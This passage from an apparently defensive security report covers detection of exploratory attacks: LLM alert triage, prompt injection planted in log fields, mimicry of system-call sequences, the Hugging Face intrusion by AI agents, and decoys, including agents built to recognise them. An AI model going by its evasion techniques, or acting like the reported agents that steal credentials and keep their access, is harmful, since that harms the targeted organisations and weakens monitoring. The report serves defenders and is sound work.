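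When a search found nothing, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if an empty result showed that the alert was harmless. This is dangerous when an attacker keeps changing its address, because a search for earlier activity from a new address will usually find nothing. One method had the model review its own verdicts, which corrected 16 mistakes but made 79 correct verdicts wrong.

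Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it in a separate context, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, or about 230, of which roughly 218 were real.

This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. All 220 alerts about failed web requests came from the attack, and none of the harmless alerts were of that type. A rule that forwarded every such alert would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives, which is better than the new system did. The hard problem for a defender is telling hostile failures from harmless ones of the same kind, and this test contained almost no such cases. The researchers also designed the system after studying mistakes on the same alerts,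 which probably inflated its score.

These models are slow, which limits where a company can use them. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing systems take 3 to 5 seconds per alert. At that rate, one model would need 12 to 19 hours to work through the 13,800 daily alerts at the supercomputing centre described earlier, which is manageable, especially with several copies. Reading 10 billion raw events a day at three seconds each would take about 350,000 copies running continuously. The model can therefore review what other detectors flag, but it can't catch attacks that those detectors miss. Designs with several models and repeated searches are probably even slower.

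Attackers can also write text that the model will read, because a log may contain details the visitor chooses, such as the web address they requested, the username they tried or the name of their software. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, placed misleading text in such fields on 120 synthetic malicious records and gave them to GPT-4o mini, an older small model. Plain commands to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack harmless. False claims to speak for the security team worked 68% of the time with a basic prompt, and 15% of the time when the prompt marked the fields as untrusted data.

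Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log and then an official verdict distorted 96% of summaries with a basic prompt, and 38% when the model could only choose from set answers. Pandey and Bhujang did not test newer models, which may resist better, or attackers who adapt their text over many attempts. Grouping thousands of failures into one case for a model to summarise could increase the damage, because misleading text in a single record might affect the model's verdict on the whole campaign.

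*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes safeguards for a system in which a model writes programs to search logs, including blocking the programs' access to outside networks, removing suspicious text before the model reads it, and comparing the results of repeated runs. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless, and that its output be treated only as advice when the alert is serious.

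A company can also let the model raise an alert's priority on its own but require other evidence before the model can close an alert. Counts are useful evidence because text planted in a log cannot change how many requests a server refused. If an account has far more refused requests than its profile predicts, the case should stay open whatever the model concludes.

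## Detecting suspicious sequences and combining weak signals

A count of refused requests doesn't show the order in which they happened, so accounts with the same count may have behaved quite differently. Suppose two accounts each have three refusals and one success in a minute. The first succeeded once and then failed three times on the same file, as a program does when it keeps retrying after losing access. The second failed on three different files and then opened a fourth, which looks more like someone searching for a way in.

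Researchers have looked for suspicious sequences inside single programs, in system logs and across whole networks. Such a sequence rarely proves an attack by itself, so defenders also need a sound way to combine it with other weak evidence.

### Short sequences inside a program

A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or send data. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) showed in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* that a program makes these calls in a fairly stable order, and that attacks on the program tend to disturb that order.

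While the program runs normally, the detector records which calls follow each call one place later, two places later, and so on. It then checks new activity for pairs of calls it has never recorded at that distance apart.

Suppose a program normally opens its settings file, reads it, closes it, connects to a server and sends a message. In a later run, it connects first, then opens a file, reads it, sends data and closes the file. Both runs contain the same five calls once each, so counting them cannot distinguish the runs. The table shows the result when the detector looks two places ahead.

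| Call | Normal run: next call | Normal run: call after that | Later run: next call | Later run: call after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | read | close | read | send (new) |
| read | close | connect | send (new) | close (new) |
| close | connect | send | none | none |
| connect | send | none | open (new) | read (new) |
| send | none | none | close (new) | none |

For a run of L calls and a detector that looks k places ahead, the number of pairs to check is

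k × (L − (k + 1)/2)

That gives seven pairs here, six of them unfamiliar. In a milder example from Forrest and colleagues, changing one call in a sequence of eight made 4 of 18 pairs (22%) unfamiliar.

They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a widely used mail program. They sent it 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses. These messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs, and almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They then ran several attacks and triggered one harmless fault. The table gives the results for their longest window, 11 calls.

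| Activity | Share of pairs that were unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Successful attack that made sendmail alter a protected file | 5.2% |
| Successful attack that took over sendmail, four runs | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Successful attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Successful attack on the printing program | 2.2% |
| Two attacks that failed because the flaw had been fixed | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Harmless fault: two accounts forwarding mail to each other | 2.3% |

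Failed attacks also left unfamiliar sequences, which may help a defender detect an exploratory attack. But the score did not separate failed attacks from successful ones, or either from an ordinary fault. The fault, a forwarding loop, scored higher than two of the successful attacks.

Forrest and colleagues did not set a threshold for raising an alarm, and they used artificial messages to define normal behaviour, so their results include no false-positive rate for real mail. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also recorded programs in everyday use for *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). The 1996 paper acknowledged a more basic limit. An intruder who logs in with someone else's password may cause no unusual sequence, because every program behaves normally.

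### Imitating normal behaviour

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose a sequence that it will accept. Wagner and Soto (2002) called this a mimicry attack. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, they changed an existing attack program until pH, a detector that grew out of Forrest's work, no longer flagged it.

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker understands the method and can work out roughly which sequences are normal by studying similar machines. Taking control of a program often requires no system calls, so a detector that checks system-call sequences may record nothing until the attacker starts to use that control. The attacker can then wait until the harmful calls would be normal, or put harmless calls between them so that the whole sequence looks familiar. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding. The detector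 they studied also ignored the details of each call, so opening a password file looked the same as opening any other file.

An attacker can wait to act until the harmful sequence would look normal, but that moment may never come, and the program may crash or behave oddly afterwards. Detectors that also check details, such as which file a program opens, leave the attacker less freedom to imitate normal behavior.

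An exploring agent also struggles to imitate normal behaviour at first, because it does not yet know what is normal on the system. Trial and error teaches it little, because a silent alarm gives it no feedback, unlike a refused request, which returns an error it can learn from. Imitation becomes easier once the agent has a stolen administrator credential, since administrators do so many different things that almost any sequence could pass as normal.

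### Predicting the next log entry

DeepLog, introduced by Du, Li and colleagues in 2017, applied the same idea to logs with a neural network. It reduces each log entry to its type, predicts the next type from the ten before it, and raises an alarm if the actual type is not among the nine or so most likely. On records from a large file-storage system, it scored 96% on a measure that combines precision with the share of anomalies found. Many later detectors copied its design and were tested on the same data.

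Those data were a weak test of sequence detection. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) re-examined five neural-network detectors and found that results depended heavily on how researchers chose the training data. Random selection let a model learn from entries written after the events in the test, which a defender could never do. Scores fell when training used only earlier entries.

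Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) examined the common public log datasets in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation of Sequence-based Anomaly Detection Techniques*. Most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of log entries, and simple checks, such as looking for entry types absent from the training data, detected them well. DeepLog became known for its results on storage records, which contain system faults rather than intrusions.

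DeepLog is therefore mainly of historical interest, and its high score is poor evidence that event order helps detect attackers. A defender can test a sequence detector by shuffling the events within each session and running it again. If the results barely change, the detector is mostly using event counts.

### How an exploring agent responds to errors

A simple guessing program's next attempt doesn't depend on the error it gets back, but an AI agent may change its attempt to deal with the error, then try a different path if the change doesn't help.

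Anzenna describes an example from the Hugging Face intrusion. After the dataset service refused to fetch data from an internal cloud address, the agents stopped asking for remote data and tried to make the service act on files and code on its own machine. The service's address check worked as designed but did not apply to those requests, so it delayed the agents by only one step.

A detector could look for this pattern by testing whether each new attempt fits the previous error. Suppose errors fall into four kinds, each requiring a different change. A fixed list would make the right change by luck 25% of the time, while an agent might make it 75% of the time. An agent is then three times as likely as a list to make the right change, and a list is three times as likely as an agent to make a wrong one. If 8 of 10 changes are right, the evidence favours an agent by 3^8 / 3^2, or 729 to 1.

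These percentages are invented, and the test would show only that the visitor adapts, which legitimate coding agents and people also do. What the visitor tries next is usually more informative, especially if they respond to a refusal by trying another account's credential.

Defenders have little public data on how strongly these signals separate attackers from everyone else. For example, the daily averages from Hugging Face mix many agents with long idle periods and do not isolate the delay after an error. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research used response times on a decoy server to help identify AI agents, which is a related but different measurement.

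Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, recommends alerts on a pace that no human could sustain. The piece comes from a company that sells security testing, and it gives no threshold. On their busiest day, the Hugging Face agents averaged one action every 11 seconds, which a person could match, but not day and night. Ordinary scripts also run all night, so an alert on nonstop activity would need to be limited to accounts that people use.

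Evidence of systematic coverage is also limited. The agents at Hugging Face divided up their work, but this does not show how completely they covered the possible paths. Systematic coverage is not unique to agents either, since the password guessers of 2008 went through usernames in alphabetical order.

The best numbers concern variation on one template. Hugging Face's roughly 17,600 actions fell into about 6,280 clusters, an average of 2.8 actions each, as you would expect if agents often tried several versions of an idea. However, the average would be the same if a few clusters were huge and thousands contained a single action. The average also depends on which actions were counted as similar.

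Security companies make stronger claims. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* claims that legitimate operations rarely cause hundreds of failed logins across four systems within ten minutes. This is plausible, but Kaspersky gives no data, and an expired password on a widely shared account might cause the same pattern. Abstract Security's *Agentic Attacks* offers fingerprints and typical behaviours for detecting AI attack tools. Defenders should measure the false-positive rate of such rules on their own records before relying on them.

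### Adding weak evidence

Correlation joins separate weak signals into one judgement about one actor. As in Threshold Random Walk, the weight of each signal is how many times likelier it is from a hostile actor than from a harmless one, known as its likelihood ratio. Instead of multiplying the ratios of independent signals, it is often easier to add their logarithms:

log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + log₂(ratio 1) + log₂(ratio 2) + …

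Suppose the odds that an actor is hostile start at 1 to 10,000, which is −13.3 on this scale. A signal that is 8 times as likely when the actor is hostile adds 3. Five such signals add 15 and bring the total to 1.7, which is odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of about 77%.

This result holds only if the signals are independent. If all five signals repeat one fact, only the first adds information, and the probability stays below 0.1%. Real signals usually fall between these extremes. The middle column of the table shows a case in which each signal after the first is only twice as likely during an attack as without one, given the earlier signals.

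| Number of signals | Independent | Partly dependent | All repeating one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 29% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 77% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 6 | 96% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

Security records often repeat the same fact. One script with an expired password can cause failed logins, a locked account, refused connections and an unusual error count. Two monitoring tools may also report the same event under different names.

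A defender can check whether two signals are independent by counting how often they appear together in ordinary records, nearly all of which are harmless. If each signal appears on 1% of harmless accounts and the two are independent, both should appear on about 1 account in 10,000. If both appear on 1 in 200, they are mostly the same signal, and the defender should give the pair a single likelihood ratio.

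Signals that did not appear also matter. Suppose a defender checks each actor for 20 independent signals, each of which appears in 40% of attacks and 5% of harmless cases. The ratio for a signal that appears is again 8, and the ratio for a missing signal is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. An actor with 5 of the 20 signals has about a 0.3% probability of being an attacker, because a real attacker would typically have shown eight. Counting only the five signals that appeared would put the probability at 77%. Among 10,000 harmless actors, about 26 would show five or more signals by chance. Analysts will often overestimate the probability of an attack if they gather everything suspicious about an account and ignore the signals they looked for and did not find.

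The likelihood ratios are uncertain because few companies have recorded enough intrusions to know how often a signal appears in attacks, although they can measure how often it appears on harmless accounts. Risk-based alerting, which Uetz and colleagues studied, avoids the need for these ratios by giving each alert a number of points and notifying an analyst when the total for a machine or user passes a limit. The points are added up like logarithms of likelihood ratios, but if someone chose them by feel, the total does not correspond to any particular probability. The total also counts the same fact several times if it is repeated, unless the rules prevent it.

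### Joining events by stage and by cause

Most intrusions involve several stages, such as getting in, stealing credentials, moving to other machines and copying data. Signs of four different stages are usually stronger evidence than four signs of one stage, because a single harmless fault is less likely to produce signs of several stages.

HOLMES, a system that Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues described in 2019, links signs of an attack by cause and effect and scores them by stage. It first matches records of system activity with known attack techniques, then joins two matches only if a provenance graph shows that one could have affected the other. Each technique belongs to one of seven stages, from the initial break-in to erasing traces. To calculate the score, HOLMES multiplies one severity value for each stage, giving later stages more weight.

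Multiplying severities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the score works much like the sum above. Using one value for each stage stops repeated signals from inflating the score, but it also discards the number of failures, which is the most distinctive feature of an exploratory attack. Ten thousand failed break-in attempts add no more to the score than one attempt of the same severity, so the score stays low until something succeeds. A defender would need to count failures separately.

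HOLMES separated attacks from harmless activity well, though only in one of DARPA's staged exercises. In *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020) applied a related approach to alerts from a commercial product. They ranked groups of linked alerts partly by whether the stages came in the expected order, and real attacks ranked above false alarms. Much of the later research replaced hand-written stages with neural networks that learn what normal links look like, but Bilot, Guerra and their colleagues reported disappointing results from this approach.

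Causal links become less useful when one program handles work for many people. A dataset worker at Hugging Face processed files from many users, so a simple graph could connect a harmless upload with everything the worker did afterwards. HOLMES removes some of these links by estimating how much an attacker would have to control for one event to influence another. The agents' commands also travelled through public datasets, so a graph that covered only programs and files on one machine would have missed this link.

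Detection rules can also fail if they assume that the stages of an attack happen in a fixed order. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained production credentials more than 11 hours before another agent first ran its own commands on a worker, so a rule that expected these stages in the opposite order would have been wrong. With hundreds of agents at work, several stages also happened at once. Waiting for the last stage would have been even worse, since Hatagale counts only 56 actions that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total.

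### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

In its first account, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that a language model sorted its security alerts and that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise". According to Anzenna, which quotes the company's later account of 27 July, Hugging Face's AI tools combined individually ambiguous signals from the monitoring of running programs, the central log system and other tools into "a coherent attack signal". The system then failed to mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call staff.

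Kaspersky and Hatagale understood the later account the same way. noze instead wrote that the signals were never correlated during the attack. This is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the words Anzenna quotes. The company seems to have at least partly connected the signals, then failed to tell the right people quickly.

The two accounts are therefore compatible, since the first explains how the company found the intrusion and the second explains why it responded slowly. The repairs listed in July had already suggested this problem, as they included changes so that a serious alert would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents read their first private files early on a Saturday, and the company locked them out on Monday. Thin weekend cover may have contributed to the delay, though this is an inference from the dates.

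Anzenna points out that Hugging Face did not say when the combined alert fired, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much time was lost because the alert paged no one. The agents gained administrator rights across several clusters about 18 hours after reading the first files. If the alert fired well before then, a prompt response might have prevented the worst of the intrusion. If it fired on Sunday, the larger problem was that correlating the signals took too long.

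Kaspersky says nobody reacted when the company's systems blocked many earlier attempts to reach forbidden addresses over several days. The first file read succeeded only a day after the agents found working credentials, so "several days" may be imprecise, or some of the attempts may have come after the agents had found another way in. Kaspersky points out that security tools often label blocked attempts as informational because the defence worked, although a blocked attacker may be about to try something else. It recommends automatically raising the priority of such events when their number jumps.

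Some of the missed signals were strong. Anzenna lists several events that could have justified an alert alone, including the use of an internal machine's cloud credentials from an outside address and the creation of a program with unusually broad control over its host. A single event that is 33,000 times more likely during an attack than during normal activity is as strong evidence as the five independent signals in the earlier example combined, and the defender does not have to judge whether several signals are independent. Elastic says that its existing rules watch for the types of behaviour seen in the intrusion, which also suggests that there were plenty of recognisable signals.

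These lists benefit from hindsight. The agents used one key to register 181 devices on the company's private network, and Kaspersky says this raised no alert. But noze reports that the key was labeled for automated software testing, and test systems may register new machines all the time. The number of registrations might have looked normal for that key, while registrations from an unfamiliar outside network probably would not have.

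Searching for suspicious text would have helped less. When Hugging Face first scanned the agents' records for stolen secrets, it found only about a quarter of those it later recovered, because the agents had compressed and scrambled the rest. Compressing and scrambling text does not hide that a credential moved to a new place or that a new device joined the network.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends tuning detection for bursts of parallel activity by agents, according to SANS. Better tuning would not have fixed the failure to page anyone. A company can reduce that risk by deciding in advance which combinations of signals must trigger a page. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a page triggered by four independent signals would have a 29% chance of being real, so about seven in ten would be false alarms. That rate is probably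 acceptable for a possible intruder in production systems on a Saturday night, provided there are only a few such pages a month.

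## What internet scanning taught defenders, and how decoys use it

The tests described so far have to separate hostile activity from ordinary work in the same records. Defenders can avoid much of this difficulty by watching things that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Researchers first did this with unused internet addresses. Companies now also use decoys inside their own networks. These are systems, accounts or credentials with no real purpose, so any contact with them is suspicious.

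### Watching unused addresses

Many organisations own more internet addresses than they have machines. No ordinary program should send anything to the spare addresses, so any traffic that arrives there is either a mistake or a sign of something hostile. It may come from worms and scanners trying addresses at random, from misconfigured machines, or from servers under attack that are replying to forged sender addresses. Researchers call a large monitored block of unused addresses a network telescope.

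Pang, Yegneswaran and colleagues measured scanning traffic in *Characteristics of Internet Background Radiation* (2004). On one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. An address that never replies receives only the opening message of a connection, which shows the service a visitor wanted but not what the visitor would have done there. Pang and colleagues therefore wrote simple decoys, programs that answered on behalf of unused addresses and kept the exchange going long enough to distinguish one worm or attack tool from another.

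Ten years later, a single computer could try every address in IPv4, the internet's main addressing system, in under an hour. Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman measured the effect on scanning in *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (2014), using a telescope of about 5.5 million addresses. In January 2014 they counted 10.8 million scans from 1.76 million machines. About 4.5 million of the scans probably came from Conficker, a worm that had been spreading since 2008. Of the remaining scans, fewer than 1 in 300 covered more than 1% of the internet, but these produced nearly 80% of the probes. Most probes reaching a typical organisation therefore came from sources that were also scanning a large part of the internet.

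Amazon runs one of the largest decoy networks, called MadPot. AWSInsider's *AWS Pulls Back the Curtain on 'MadPot,' Its Internal Security Intelligence Tech* (2023) reported over 100 million contacts a day, and CRN's *Amazon Security Chief On Stopping 2.7 Trillion EC2 Attacks* reported 750 million a day the following year. Antipov's *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (2026) put the figure at about 2 billion by December 2026. MadPot has tens of thousands of decoys, so each one receives an average of between 20,000 and 100,000 contacts a day.

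Amazon may have added decoys or changed what it counts, so scanning itself may not have grown twentyfold. Comparing different targets within the same network is more useful. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose about 800%, from 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technology rose about 80%. Extra decoys could still explain part of the gap if a larger share of the new ones imitated AI software.

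Scanners find new machines quickly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says they find a new decoy within about 90 seconds and that the first attempt to exploit it comes after about three minutes. For decoys that imitate AI software, the median wait for an attack fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

### Why volume says little about danger

The number of attempts is a poor guide to which ones matter. On 17 October 2026, a MadPot decoy received an attempt to exploit a pair of flaws now known as PHP2Shell. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, reports that the attempt came through a commercial anonymity service, four days before anyone publicly disclosed the flaws. According to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026), attempts later reached the millions. The early attempt was more worrying than any one of those millions because no patch existed yet,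 but a list sorted by volume would have put it at the bottom.

Most visitors to a decoy also never try to exploit it. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment from May to July 2026 with a decoy server that appeared to offer tools to AI agents. About 1,000 sources reached the server and 596 of them used its protocol, but only 24 went on to exploit it. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and searched for stored secrets 248 times. A defender who only counted visitors could not have distinguished them from the other 97.6%.

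MadPot's early figures show a similar drop. In 2023, Amazon could classify about 500,000 of the 100 million daily contacts, or 0.5%, as malicious. Some of the rest may also have been malicious, since many visitors may have left before revealing their purpose.

### Subtracting the background

Since most probes go to everyone, a defender can remove whatever also appears at unrelated places and look at what is left. Suppose a telescope covers a share s of all addresses. A source that tries m addresses at random reaches the telescope at least once with probability

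1 − (1 − s)^m

The 2014 telescope covered about 0.15% of the internet's main address space. It had about a 78% chance of recording a source that tried 1,000 random addresses, and about a 99.9% chance of recording one that tried 5,000. But a source that tried only the 256 addresses of one company would not have appeared in its data. If the company deletes every source the telescope recorded, the remaining sources will be those that concentrate on the company, along with a few small random scanners.

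The same comparison works on usernames, passwords and the content of requests. At Lawrence Berkeley, it would have removed most of the password guessing but left the 88-machine campaign that Javed and Paxson found, because that campaign did not appear in the other sites' records.

However, an attack can be both common and dangerous. An unpatched server is as vulnerable to someone who tries PHP2Shell on the whole internet as to someone who chose that server. The defender can reasonably remove background failures from the analysts' queue, but should still check whether any background attempt succeeded. Deleting by address alone is also risky because an attacker can work through a relay that many scanners use.

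Subtracting background noise becomes less useful as attackers get better at varying their appearance. The security researcher hrbrmstr, who runs a small group of decoys with a colleague, considers plain background noise "increasingly of little value". The decoys in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) instead offered visitors something to steal.

### How decoys work inside a network

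On the open internet, contact with a decoy means very little, because scanners contact everything. Internet scanners cannot normally reach a company's internal network, so contact with a decoy there is much stronger evidence of an intruder. A decoy can be a server, a storage folder, a user account or a password in a file. AWS describes private decoy resources in a customer's cloud account that trigger an alert when someone opens them.

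Decoys are well suited to detecting exploratory attacks because the more an intruder explores, the more likely it is to touch one. If 1% of the things an intruder may touch are decoys, the chance of touching at least one in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 18% after 20 attempts, 50% after 69 and 95% after 300. The same formula describes how repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success.

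The defender also needs the attacker to touch a decoy before finding a working path. Suppose each attempt has a chance d of touching a decoy and a separate chance p of success. Attempts that do neither leave the contest as it was, so the decoy comes first with probability

d / (d + p)

| Attacker's success rate | Decoy comes first if 1% of targets are decoys | Decoy comes first if 5% are decoys |
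|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 33% |

An attacker who has to guess blindly will almost always touch a decoy first, even if decoys are rare, but one with good information usually won't. Failure counts are also weak against well-informed attackers. However, a decoy can raise an alarm on the first contact, while Threshold Random Walk needs several failures.

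These figures assume that the attacker cannot recognise decoys and spreads attempts evenly over everything within reach. The second assumption is often wrong. An attacker who makes 300 attempts on only 15 machines has a 14% chance of hitting a decoy, rather than 95%, because repeat attempts on a real machine add no risk. An attacker using an employee's account may also go only where that employee normally goes, and so never touch a decoy in a rarely used part of the network.

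Attackers' preference for some targets over others can also help the defender, if the decoys are in places attackers prefer. A file that seems to hold administrator passwords will attract more interest than a random machine. If good placement raises the chance that each attempt reaches a decoy from 1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts does so rises from 18% to 64%.

Harmless programs also touch decoys. A company's vulnerability scanner contacts every machine, so the defender has to exempt it. Coding agents are harder to deal with, because one that tried 300 things at random would have a 95% chance of touching at least one decoy.

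Decoy credentials largely avoid this problem. An employee or a coding agent might open a file containing a fake password by accident, but there is rarely an innocent reason to try the password. The defender can therefore record who reads the file and raise the alarm only when someone tries the password.

### Following stolen decoy credentials

A decoy credential can also show that apparently unrelated visitors are the same attacker. Between 29 August and 3 September 2026, a thief using six rented cloud machines in Asia, Europe and the United States took 53 fake Amazon credentials from hrbrmstr's decoys. In each run, the thief's script rotated through 43 to 473 false identities, posing as web browsers and well-known AI companies' crawlers, so that a limit on requests from any one kind of visitor would not stop it.

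Whoever ran the script tried the stolen credentials within ten seconds, each time on the cheapest text-generating model in Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. This was probably a test of whether the credentials could be used to buy AI computing. The fake credentials raised an alert as soon as the thief used them. On the last day, one attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the decoys, so the decoys' connection records could not have linked it to the thefts.

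The agents at Hugging Face relied heavily on stolen credentials, so they might have used a fake one too. A decoy credential among the production secrets they read on the morning of 11 July could have raised an alarm hours before they gained administrator rights, provided they tried it and somebody responded to the alarm.

### The agent in Amazon's decoy network

Amy Herzog, the security chief of AWS, published MadPot research on 3 December 2026 that described a probable AI agent attacking a decoy. The decoy posed as a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to AI agents. Each tool comes with a written description, and some of the decoy's fake tools appeared to fetch cloud credentials or run commands.

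*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the visitor asked for the list of tools and, 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, picked the one that returned credentials. Within ten seconds it had tested the fake credentials and opened a second connection. It then set up scheduled jobs to keep its access, mapped the account's storage and users, and requested a key for Bedrock. Next it tried five ways of copying out the artificial data, changing its method when one failed. The visit took 12.7 minutes and included 94 actions, with no syntax errors.

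The average gap between actions was about eight seconds, close to the 11 seconds on the busiest day at Hugging Face, so a limit based on the average rate would have missed this visitor too. The individual gaps are more revealing. Antipov reports that about a quarter of them were under half a second, and that the longest, between 30 and 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed tactics. A person could not keep acting within half a second, and a simple script would have no need for the long pauses.

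Amazon has only "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous agent, which seems about right. It argues that a person would have needed much longer to understand unfamiliar tools and that a fixed script would not have known how to use them. But the protocol lists each tool's inputs in a standard format, so a script could search the descriptions for words such as "credentials" and fill in the inputs. The 348 milliseconds would fit such a script at least as well as a language model. The change of method after a failure is better evidence of an agent, though a script can also try five methods in turn.

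This visitor made no syntax errors, which is bad news for defenders who hope to catch intruders through clumsy mistakes. Human attackers mistype commands, and scripts break when a system differs from the one their author expected. Some of the visitor's attempts to remove data did fail, and a real system could have recorded those failures, but there would have been only a few, probably too few for a test that depends on counting them. The decoy didn't need failures to detect the visitor, because nobody had a legitimate reason to connect to it.

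### Telling agents from other visitors

Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, built decoys to find AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025), Reworr and Volkov describe a fake login server containing hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. They also measured how quickly visitors replied, because people take longer than models. In about three months the server recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight of them, about one in a million, appeared to come from AI agents.

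That count could be too low, since an agent that ignored the planted instructions would have looked like any other visitor. It is also out of date. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoys captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a system's defences by attacking it. Moses says criminals were using the framework for real campaigns, and that the requests included the agents' operating memory from them. A target normally can't see this memory, so a decoy that receives it can provide much better evidence than a log of refused connections. According to Faisal, another decoy, posing as a language-model server, recorded someone directing a team of agents to guess passwords and look for flaws.

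### Whether agents recognise decoys

Records from decoys cannot show how often agents recognise them, because an agent that recognises a decoy from a distance leaves no record there. In the experiment that OffSeq summarises, 572 sources used the decoy's protocol but did not exploit the decoy. Some may have become suspicious, but others were probably compiling lists of servers.

In a laboratory test, researchers can see what the agent did in every case. In *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, Schoenhentz (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code agent against a deliberately vulnerable network that contained one decoy. The agent touched the decoy during its first scan, and a script blocked the agent's address. This was a single demonstration by Trapster, the company that makes the decoy. The agent had instructions to begin by surveying the network, with no mention of decoys, so it was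 almost certain to touch this one. An agent told to avoid detection might have behaved differently.

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools for recognising decoys. They placed 12 vulnerable machines and 8 decoys on an isolated network and let the agent spend between $1 and $5 on model use per run. The agent used OpenAI's o3-mini, an early-2025 model much weaker than current ones.

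One tool sent unusual opening messages to a machine and compared its replies with those of known decoys and real servers. It rejected four of the eight decoys and no real machines. A simpler check, which read only the name and version a machine announces, rejected three decoys and one real machine.

The agent could use the other tool only after breaking in. This tool ran harmless commands to see whether the machine behaved consistently, then tested whether it could send data to a collector elsewhere on the network. It classified all 16 test machines correctly, but the researchers had set every decoy to block this traffic and every real machine to allow it. The tool would mistake real servers for decoys if they also restricted outgoing data. A company can therefore defeat this check by applying the same restrictions to both, which would also make it harder to steal data from the real servers.

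With the tools, the agent's average waste on a decoy it had entered fell from $0.50 to about $0.04. With $5 to spend, it broke into 3.66 real machines on average, compared with 3.00 when it divided the money evenly and 2.33 when it chose targets at random. It could break into four at most. Each average comes from only three runs, so the gap between 3.66 and 3.00 may be partly luck. With $1, all three approaches did equally well.

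Recognising decoys in advance helped the agent less than knowing when to give up. Without the tool for recognising decoys, the agent still broke into an average of 3.33 real machines. When Xie and colleagues instead removed a rule that steered it away from targets it had already put a lot of effort into, the average fell to 0.33.

The study measured how cheaply an agent can attack, not whether it can stay hidden. The first tool has to contact a machine to judge it, and on an internal network, contacting a decoy would be enough to set off the alarm. The agent would save money by moving on, but the defender would already know it was there. An attacker can reduce its chance of detection only by using clues it can read without contacting the decoy, such as an odd name or the decoy's absence from the company's documents.

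If an attacker could rule out half of the decoys from such clues, 300 attempts would still reach a decoy about 78% of the time. If it could rule out 90% of them, the chance would fall to 26%. Nobody seems to have measured how well current agents recognize decoys on a real company's network, where they could read internal documents and messages for hints. A defender can make decoys harder to recognize by giving them ordinary names and mentioning them in the same files that list real systems.

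Some decoys are also meant to slow an attacker down after it makes contact. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* tested nine kinds of trap on seven AI models in October 2026, including misleading documents and files that take a long time to decode. Tracebit sells decoys and supplied the alerts for hrbrmstr's fake credentials. The company argues that a trap can give staff time to respond after the first alarm, which would be particularly useful against an agent that completes 94 actions in under 13 minutes.

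## What fuzzing taught defenders about finding rare successes

A decoy can reveal an intruder, but the defender still has to work out which of the intruder's attempts succeeded. Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on very large numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. Nearly all the inputs are useless, but a few expose a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

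Testers have some advantages over defenders. A crash is hard to miss, whereas a successful break-in may look like ordinary work. A tester can also rerun the same input at any time, while an investigator may have only the records of an attack. But fuzzing researchers have measured how often their methods for sorting results go wrong, and those measurements are useful to defenders who must sort thousands of failed attempts.

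### From many crashes to few flaws

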